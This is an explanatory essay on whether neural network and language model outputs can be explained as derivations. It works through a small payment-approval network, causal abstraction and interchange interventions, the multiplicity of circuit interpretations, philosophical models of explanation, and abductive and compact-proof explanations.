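# Can the outputs of neural networks be explained as derivations, and what does insight mean for a statistical model?

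## What a neural network computes, and what the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It combines input numbers with the weights to produce output numbers. If words or pixels are coded as numbers, such a function can label a photograph or continue a sentence. Engineers choose the general form of the function and a procedure that adjusts the weights to fit examples, but they do not choose the weights themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

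Anyone who has the weights can exactly repeat the calculation behind an output, but the result is a very long list of multiplications and additions, which is not what most people want when they ask why a model gave an answer. A derivation is ordinarily a series of steps that leads from premises to a conclusion and shows why the conclusion follows. Whether a network's output has one depends on how much importance we give to the steps and how much to showing why. Psychologists use "insight" for a solution that arrives suddenly and brings a new way of seeing the problem. Networks also sometimes produce answers or acquire abilities abruptly, but it is unclear how much of the psychologists' notion applies to a system developed by fitting numbers to data.

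### A network small enough to check by hand

Take three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either 0 or 1, and compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_3 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is above 0 and "no" otherwise. $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. Units that operate in parallel form a layer, so this network has one hidden layer and an output.

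A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. For the input (1, 1, 0), $h_1$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The sum inside $h_2$ is 0 − 1, which is negative, so $h_2$ is 0. Then $y$ = 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the answer is "yes". For (0, 1, 1), $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, so $y$ = −1.5 and the answer is "no".

Without the cut-off at 0, the two layers would reduce to the single weighted sum $3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 2.5$, which gives "yes" for (1, 0, 0), where the real network gives "no". Much of the power of neural networks comes from small nonlinear steps like this one, repeated a very large number of times.

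A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-y})$, turns the score $y$ into a probability. A score of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 for "yes", and −1.5 gives about 0.18.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines such a model as one that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given some text. Each forward pass through the network produces one such list of probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

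Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ part works on one position at a time and has the same structure as the tiny network's hidden layer, but with thousands of units. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, as the formulas in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show.

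Because the layers only add to the stream, each word's final score is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sum shows how much each component added to a given word's score. This is a limited kind of explanation, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier components wrote into the stream, and the sum doesn't show how the contributions came about.

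The last step turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program can always take the most probable word, so that the same text always gets the same continuation. More often it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature to favor the more probable words. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59. So when a model writes "the" in this example, the network has given the word a probability of 0.33 and a random draw has selected it. In what follows, explaining an output means first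 explaining the probabilities.

### Training, and what "statistical model" leaves open

Training starts from more or less random weights and a measure of error, the loss. For language models, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over a very large body of text. Further rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and gives the kind of response that people prefer.

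Suppose the tiny network's training data pair the input (1, 1, 0) with "yes". The network gives "yes" a probability of 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. One adjustment raises the weight on $h_1$ from 2 to 2.1, which increases $y$ to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, and reduces the loss to 0.18. Training makes this change because it raises the probability of the right output, regardless of what $h_1$ means or whether the route from input to answer is sensible.

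A network trained in this way is a statistical model, which is a function that assigns probabilities to possible outputs and whose parameters are fitted to data. This definition covers how the parameters got their values but not which procedure they carry out, so it does not imply that a statistical model can only repeat frequencies, as people sometimes assume. For example, a table with eight rows, one for each possible input to the tiny network, could store the probability of "yes" for each input. The table is also a statistical model and agrees with the network on every input, but it never adds anything up, and nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs alone. Nor does the definition imply that a network works through steps, since a trained network might behave like the table on some questions and like the formula on others.

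### Four senses of derivation

People who ask for the derivation of an output may want any of four things. For the examples, suppose the tiny network approves payments, $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether each of two managers has signed, and $x_3$ records whether someone has marked the payment urgent.

- A *calculation* is the arithmetic that the network performs: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 2 × 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above 0.
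- A *proof* is a logical argument that the output must be what it is: whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the answer is "yes" whatever $x_3$ may be.
- A *process* is the series of meaningful steps that the network in fact computes: it works out whether both managers have signed, and that result produces the "yes".
- A *justification* is an argument that the answer is right, whoever found it: company rules require two signatures, the payment has two, so approval is correct.

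In a network this small, the distinctions between the four can seem fussy, but they become clear in a large one. Suppose a language model is asked whether 91 is divisible by 7 and replies "Yes". The justification is that 7 × 13 = 91. The complete calculation runs to billions of operations that no one will ever read. The process is harder to identify. The model may have retrieved the product 7 × 13, split 91 into 70 and 21, or favoured "yes" because questions of this form usually have that answer. The justification is equally good in all three cases, so it is no evidence about which occurred. A model that writes out "7 × 13 = 91" has given a justification, but whether that line also describes the process is a separate question. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, counts it among the critical questions still open.

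### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability tries to establish the processes by which neural networks produce their outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field's aim as reverse engineering what a network computes and specifying it, if possible, as explicitly as pseudocode, the half-formal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms.

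The tiny network makes this look easier than it is, because each of its hidden units has one readable meaning. Units in large networks often lack one. For example, a single unit may respond to pictures of both cats and cars, so a label for it explains little. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns of activity across many units that each represent one recognisable property. The leading explanation for why this is necessary is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Once researchers have candidate features, they look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

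We can test any such account by changing an internal value during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts. In the tiny network, with input (1, 1, 0), overwriting $h_1$ with 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5 and changes the answer from "yes" to "no", as it should if $h_1$ represents that both managers have signed. On the input (0, 1, 1), $h_2$ equals 1, and an observer can correctly infer from it that the payment is urgent and the first manager has not signed. Overwriting $h_2$ with 0 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.18 to 0.38, but the answer is still "no". $h_2$ only takes the values 0 and 1, and switching between them never changes the answer on any input.

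Findings of this kind have led researchers to seek fuller explanations. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) traces a shift from asking whether a property is present in a network's activity, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking which algorithm connects input and output. Identifying a process, in the sense used here, requires an answer to the last question, and the answers are often partial. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They also warn that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour of interest may run over hundreds.

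Researchers also differ somewhat on what the steps of a process can consist of. Barez and colleagues tie the word "feature" to concepts that people can interpret, while granting that networks may use other concepts that nobody has words for. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent ones, whether or not a person could name them. If networks rely heavily on units that people cannot name, some processes will have steps that no sentence describes accurately, and a readable derivation of those outputs will be at best an approximation.

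### Where a change can be sudden

Sudden understanding in a model can refer to a change on any of three timescales. One is training, when the weights change and an ability may appear quickly. The best-known case is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply long after the network has fitted its training data.

Within a single forward pass, the weights stay fixed while the residual stream changes from layer to layer. Researchers can put the vector after any layer through the model's final scoring step, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) treats the stream as a path, each point of which maps to a distribution over tokens. A sudden change here means that the most likely word changes from one layer to the next, before the model has written anything.

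While a model writes a solution, its weights stay fixed, but each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can abandon one approach partway through and take up another. The switch may reflect something the network computed, but the random draw of a token can also cause it. In the textbook example, "that" has a probability of 0.08, so it will be drawn about eight times in a hundred, and every later token will then depend on it.

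An abrupt change on any of these timescales has only half of what psychologists mean by insight, because it need not involve a new way of seeing the problem. A change can also look abrupt because of how it is measured. Suppose training steadily raises the weight on $h_1$ in the tiny network from 0 to 2 and changes nothing else. For the input (1, 1, 0), the score $y$ rises linearly from −0.5 to 1.5, but the answer flips from "no" to "yes" when the weight passes 0.5, so an observer who records only answers will report a jump.

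## When a step-by-step account explains an output

Every output of a neural network has a derivation, which is the arithmetic of its forward pass. If $f$ is the network, $x$ the input and $y$ the output, a complete record of that arithmetic is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation", though they think it is seldom a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Most people will agree, but the judgment needs an argument, since the record is true and complete.

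### What the arithmetic leaves out

People who reject a network's arithmetic as an explanation of its output usually complain that it is too long to follow, that its numbers mean nothing, and that a record of one run doesn't help predict the next.

The complaint about length is right for a language model. But the payment network's account takes only three lines, and someone who reads them without knowing what $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for still does not learn why a payment went through. A shorter record is also not always better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is not obviously more illuminating than the file it compresses. They want compression that exploits a regularity and is understandable to a person.

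The complaint about meaning needs more support than it usually gets, because explanations in general don't need meaningful steps. Physicists explain the speed of a falling stone without supposing that anything inside the stone represents anything. Meaning matters here because someone who asks why the network approved a payment is asking about payments and signatures, and a list of products of weights doesn't mention either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. All three conditions hold for $h_1$. Setting it to 1 on a payment with a single signature raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5, and the network approves the payment as if it had two signatures.

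The complaint about single runs is partly mistaken. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts the view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, which lets us answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who has a network's weights can answer any such question about it by changing a number and running it again. By this standard, the arithmetic is a better explanation than almost any in biology, but it doesn't show in advance which changes matter.

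Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a good example from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts. Researchers found that when they stuck a written label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, which ordinary testing had given no reason to expect. They then found units inside the model that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The complete arithmetic had included those units all along. Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for someone's purposes. On that definition, a person can have every weight of a network and still find it opaque.

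### Valid deductions that do not explain

Philosophers have tried before to define explanation as derivation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed what became known as the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". To explain an event, on this model, is to deduce a statement of it, $E$, from general laws $L$ and particular conditions $C$:

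$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E.$$

The deduction must be valid and require at least one of the laws. The premises must be true and testable by observation.

A forward pass nearly fits the account on which explaining something means deriving it from a law and particular conditions. The network's formula covers every possible input, much as a law covers every case. The particular input supplies the conditions, and the output follows from the two together. The formula is not a law of nature, since more training would change it, but anyone willing to overlook that difference has to accept the arithmetic as an explanation of the output.

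The best-known objection to the model is the flagpole example, usually traced to Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose a pole is 15 metres tall and the sun stands about 37 degrees above the horizon. The length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, so it is 15 / 0.75 = 20 metres, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But the same law also lets us deduce the height from the shadow, since 20 × 0.75 = 15. That deduction is just as valid and its premises are just as true, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 15 metres tall. Similarly, a score of 1.5 in the payment network occurs only when both managers have signed, so someone who knows the weights and the score can deduce the signatures, but the score doesn't explain why the managers signed.

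This objection does not apply to the arithmetic of a forward pass, which runs from causes to effects. An example of Wesley Salmon's poses a bigger problem. No man who regularly takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant; John regularly takes them; so John does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with why John does not become pregnant. A complete record of a forward pass has the same defect on a much larger scale, because it does not distinguish operations that would have changed the output if altered from those that would not.

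A derivation explains an output only if it is in terms that fit the question, follows steps the network actually uses, and leaves out what makes no difference, which in a large network is nearly everything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also match the model's activity, layer by layer. The rule "Approve if both managers have signed" is behaviourally faithful to the eight-row table of stored answers, but not explanatorily faithful, because the table contains no step that checks signatures.

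### Testing a proposed process by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory that provides a test of whether a system really carries out the steps in an account of its output. Geiger and colleagues use it to define when any system, whether a brain or a neural network, carries out a given algorithm. Their example algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two agree ($B_1$) and whether the last two agree ($B_2$), and returns 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs agree and the answer is 1. For (1, 0, 0, 0), only the last pair agrees and the answer is 0.

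The candidate network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and the other two do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The later layers output 0 when the algorithm's answer is 1, and a positive number when the algorithm's answer is 0.

To claim that this network carries out the algorithm, a researcher has to state a mapping from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. Here $B_1$ corresponds to the first pair of hidden units. It is 1 when the two units are equal, which happens only when $x_1 = x_2$, and 0 when they differ. $B_2$ corresponds to the second pair in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

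The test, called an interchange intervention, swaps hidden values from one input into the network's run on another. The first pair of hidden units is (0, 0) on the input (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) on the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 0) again but overwrites the pair with (1, 0). In the algorithm, the matching operation changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $B_2$ at 1, so the answer should change from 1 to 0. The network's output rises above 0, as it should.

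If the algorithm is right, swapping the values of the first pair of units between two inputs with the same $B_1$ should not change the answer. For example, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) set the pair to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $B_1$ is 0 for both. Swapping these values leaves the answer unchanged because the later layers use only the sum of the two units.

In general terms, the condition is

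$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

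Large networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts, called the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100 per cent and an approximate one below that. The theory does not specify which swaps to try, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so a score depends partly on which inputs the researchers choose. In a large network, a variable also seldom corresponds to a few whole units as neatly as $B_1$ does. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) therefore rotates the vector of activity, so that the new coordinates are mixtures of units, and matches each variable with some of those coordinates.

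### Many explanations for one network

A network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, in more than one way. One method checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify which method a particular network uses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which was small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit in it.

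Researchers searched a neural network for circuits that still computed XOR after the rest of the network was deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit of a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activity, and found 45,543 in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might hold the algorithms' variables. To test each mapping, they swapped in activity from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every swap, under 159 different mappings between them. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

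When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network they trained had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, though the effect levelled off after four gates. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so there were few ways to test competing interpretations against each other, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

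Part of the trouble is the freedom to choose a mapping. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the four-bit task. One variable, $D_2$, computes the whole answer from the four bits in a single step, and the output copies it. Another variable, $D_1$, checks whether the first two bits agree, and the output ignores it. The circuit looks like a one-step process with an unused variable, yet it matches the two-step algorithm exactly, under every swap, if $B_1$ is taken to be $D_1$ and $B_2$ is taken to be 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same value. This is because changing $B_1$ while holding $B_2$ fixed now means changing $D_1$ and $D_2$ together, and $D_2$ is the answer.

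Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the swap tests on any network that solves the task, as long as the mapping can be any reversible function. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses any information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, each layer still holds the entire input, so an elaborate enough mapping can recover the input, carry out the algorithm, and select whichever internal state produces the required output.

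Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than their theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a language model is given a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it has to supply the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the mapping and tested a simple algorithm that works out the order of the names and then chooses one. The swaps matched the algorithm 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Philosophers of mind ran into a similar problem decades earlier. If any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues recount how such "triviality arguments" persuaded many that implementation needs stricter criteria.

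*Interpretability at Scale* takes a stricter approach and allows only rotations. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of rotations rose during training in step with the model's own ability, whereas an eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100 per cent from the start. This makes rotations seem more trustworthy. However, the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

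Testing whether a mapping generalises is a check that does not rest on that assumption. Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and the mapping failed on sentences with different names. If it had located a step of the network's own process, it should have worked for the new names too. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction should guide which mappings to admit. The check is not conclusive, since the flexible mappings did work on new sentences that used familiar names.

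In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone should expect a single correct account. Life scientists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and Williams and colleagues would judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together. It helps much less with the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the level and the purpose fixed, and two accounts that assign different gates to the same unit conflict even if both are useful.

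Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite position, that a trained network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to uncover. They argue that if an account correctly predicted a network's activity at each layer, including under interventions, it would be close to a miracle for the account to be badly wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how many different predictions the account has got right. In the XOR network, tens of thousands of accounts passed the tests, so passing them was unsurprising. There is much better reason to believe that an account describes the process if it uses a tightly restricted mapping and succeeds on many kinds of new input.

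### Whether a short account has to exist

A good test of step-by-step accounts doesn't help if no short account exists. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and founder of a software company, argued in the essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that there need not be one. He relies on what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find the result of some processes is to go through every step. His standard example is rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when either it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, it becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, the successive colours of that cell look random, and no one has found a real shortcut to the millionth colour or proved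 that none exists.

Wolfram built simple learning systems out of rules like this. He changed them at random and kept the changes that did not worsen performance on a task. The systems learned, but their inner workings were intricate and varied from one run to another. He concluded that training puts together pieces of irreducible computation that happen to produce the right result, and that there is no general reason to expect an explanation of how the trained system works that a person could follow.

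The weakest premise is that training does not tend to favour orderly solutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do well on unseen cases only by exploiting regularities in the data, and that a regularity is something that allows a shorter description. This is a fair point about behaviour, but a network could still produce regular behaviour through messy computation.

A system can be irreducible in general and still have particular behaviours with short explanations. Rule 30 is an example. The cell just beyond the left edge of its pattern is white, with a white left neighbour and a black right neighbour, so it always turns black. Cells further out have only white around them and stay white. The edge therefore moves one place to the left at each step, and after a million steps it is a million places from the start. There may be no such shortcut for the centre of the same pattern.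 Similarly, some behaviours of a network may have short explanations even if others do not.

A process that cannot be shortened can still be intelligible. Totalling a thousand invoices requires taking account of every one, yet each step of the addition is easy to understand. An irreducible process in a network might also have readable steps, but an explanation would fail if the steps matched no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the optimistic conjecture as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They offer no argument that it is true. The behaviour in question still needs to be examined, whether one shares their optimism or Wolfram's pessimism.

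### The older dispute over rules in networks

Cognitive scientists had a version of this disagreement in 1988. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, Paul Smolensky argued that an exact account of what a network does must describe its units and the equations that govern them. Rules stated in everyday concepts describe its behaviour only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If he is right, a readable derivation can be useful and still go wrong in unusual cases.

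Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John because thoughts have parts, which mental processes can rearrange. A network that only associates one pattern of activity with another gives no reason why the two abilities should go together. If a network does have such parts and operates on them, then in their view it is just one way of building a system of symbols and rules, and the explanation lies in the symbols.

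Smolensky answered that a vector can have parts without keeping them in separate places. Let the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for John, Ann and Mary, and let the direction (0.6, 0.8) mark the person who loves and (−0.8, 0.6) the person who is loved. "John loves Mary" is then

$$1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 3 \times (-0.8,\ 0.6) = (-1.8,\ 2.6).$$

Multiplying the vector by the first direction gives 0.6 × (−1.8) + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1, which is John, and multiplying it by the second gives 3, which is Mary, although neither −1.8 nor 2.6 stands for anyone by itself. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that only the two numbers are really present in the network, so only they can cause anything, and that John and Mary are parts only in the theorist's description.

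In 1988 this was largely an argument about what networks could do in principle. Researchers can now test it in a real network with a swap, and because the two directions are at right angles, the mapping the swap needs is only a rotation. Replacing John with Ann in the first direction, and leaving the second alone, turns the vector into (−1.2, 3.4). If the network then answers questions as though Ann loves Mary, and the swap also works for names and sentences that weren't used to find the directions, the parts have effects of their own. If its answers change in some unrelated way, Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the parts have no such effects in that network.

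## Explaining an output by logical proof

Swapping values tests an account of a network only on the inputs researchers choose, so an account that has passed every swap so far may still fail the next one. A proof covers all the inputs. Since a network is an exactly defined function, any claim about its outputs is mathematical, and someone may be able to prove or refute it. Such a proof shows how the network behaves, whereas a machine-checked proof of a mathematical answer shows that the answer is true. For example, one could prove that the payment network approves every payment with two signatures, even if the company's rules required three.

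### Inputs that guarantee an output

A proof more selective than the full arithmetic picks out the inputs that are enough to force the output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, define explanation in this way. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. If $F$ describes the network, $C$ is the list of input values and $E$ is the output, an abductive explanation is a part $C_m$ of the list such that

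$$C_m \wedge F \models E.$$

This means every input that shares the values in $C_m$ produces the output $E$. The explanation must also be minimal, meaning that removing any value from $C_m$ breaks the guarantee.

For the payment (1, 1, 0), the explanation is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, which guarantee a "yes" whatever $x_3$ is. One signature isn't enough, since the network outputs "no" for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A payment with no signatures, such as (0, 0, 1), has two explanations, because either missing signature guarantees "no" by itself.

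An explanation can be minimal without being the smallest. Suppose a different network approves a payment if the director or both managers have signed, and in this case all three have signed. The director's signature alone guarantees approval, and so do the two managers' signatures together. Both explanations are minimal, because removing any signature from either one removes the guarantee, but the first is smaller.

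To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all the input values and tries to drop them one at a time. At each step it calls a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Here the constraints describe a counterexample, an input that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different output. For the input (1, 1, 0), the solver finds the counterexample (0, 1, 0) when the program tries to drop $x_1$, and (1, 0, 0) when it tries to drop $x_2$, so the program keeps both values. The solver finds no counterexample for $x_3$, so the program drops it.

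The whole network must be written as constraints for the solver, and the difficult part is the cut-off at 0. Ignatiev and colleagues set each hidden unit's weighted sum equal to $h - s$, where neither number can be negative, and add a switch that forces $h$ to be 0 in one position and $s$ to be 0 in the other. The first unit of the payment network becomes $x_1 + x_2 - 1 = h_1 - s_1$. Once every switch is set, only linear arithmetic remains, which is easy. But each unit has its own switch, so 20 units allow about a million combinations and 40 units about a trillion. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without trying them, but no known method does this quickly for every network. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still, because the number of calls to the solver can also grow exponentially.

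Ignatiev and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. For networks with 9 to 32 inputs, the better of two solvers typically found a minimal explanation in a fraction of a second, and the explanations kept about 60 per cent of the inputs on average. When the inputs were the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, finding a minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average, and no search for a smallest one finished within an hour. Faster solvers already existed in 2018, and Ignatiev and colleagues expected them to handle larger networks. But language models have billions of weights and a far larger range of possible inputs.

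The explanations for digits were also large. They kept 64 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 500, because the guarantee has to hold for every way of filling in the others, including pictures that no one would ever draw. The choice of pixels depended on the order in which the program tried to drop them. When it started from the top left corner, it kept the bottom part of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that this explanation is logically correct but gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network recognised the digit. They got more sensible results by dropping the pixels furthest from the centre first, but they chose that order themselves rather than deriving it from the network.

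This problem is probably worse for language models. A few words in a prompt can rarely guarantee the next token regardless of the rest, because the rest could include an instruction to answer differently. So the smallest set of words that guarantees an answer might be nearly the whole prompt.

Abductive explanations also depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, so the table of eight stored answers has the same explanations as the payment network. A proof of this kind can therefore be complete without showing anything about how the system produced the output.

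### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Other proofs do depend on what happens inside the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how often a small transformer is right across all its possible inputs. The transformer has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

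The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. If the input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and running them all takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works, but adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

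Gross and colleagues found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so after the softmax each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input (40, 12, 42, 7), 42 gets about 92 per cent of the attention and 40 gets nearly all of the rest, so the model mostly copies 42.

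A shorter proof uses this knowledge to avoid running every case. It consists of a general argument that a certain procedure never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design, and a record of running the procedure on one model's weights. Wherever the procedure skips part of the calculation, it uses the worst case for that part. The result is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy.

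One strategy uses the fact that the attention head averages what it reads. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, such as (3, 3, 50, 20) and (17, 17, 50, 20), it must also be right on (3, 17, 50, 20). The procedure then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. A more compact strategy also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. It treats all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst case in the group.

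| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle sums of unknown quantities. Suppose one quantity is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, and another is the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the worst value of each gives 0. The better procedure moves the case-dependent part of the second quantity into the first before looking for the worst value. This doubles the proven accuracy.

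Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and trained another 604 models to pick the largest from lists of other lengths. Across the strategies, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, and some short proofs proved almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter when the simplified picture of attention was closer to the model's actual weights.

These proofs give a true bound even if the researchers misread the model, but the bound would then be weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that come from other methods, since an accurate and simple explanation should yield a short proof with a tight bound. This helps when too many accounts pass the same swap tests. But it grades only what matters to accuracy, and two accounts that lead to equally good proofs would still get the same grade. Gross and colleagues acknowledge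 that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models.

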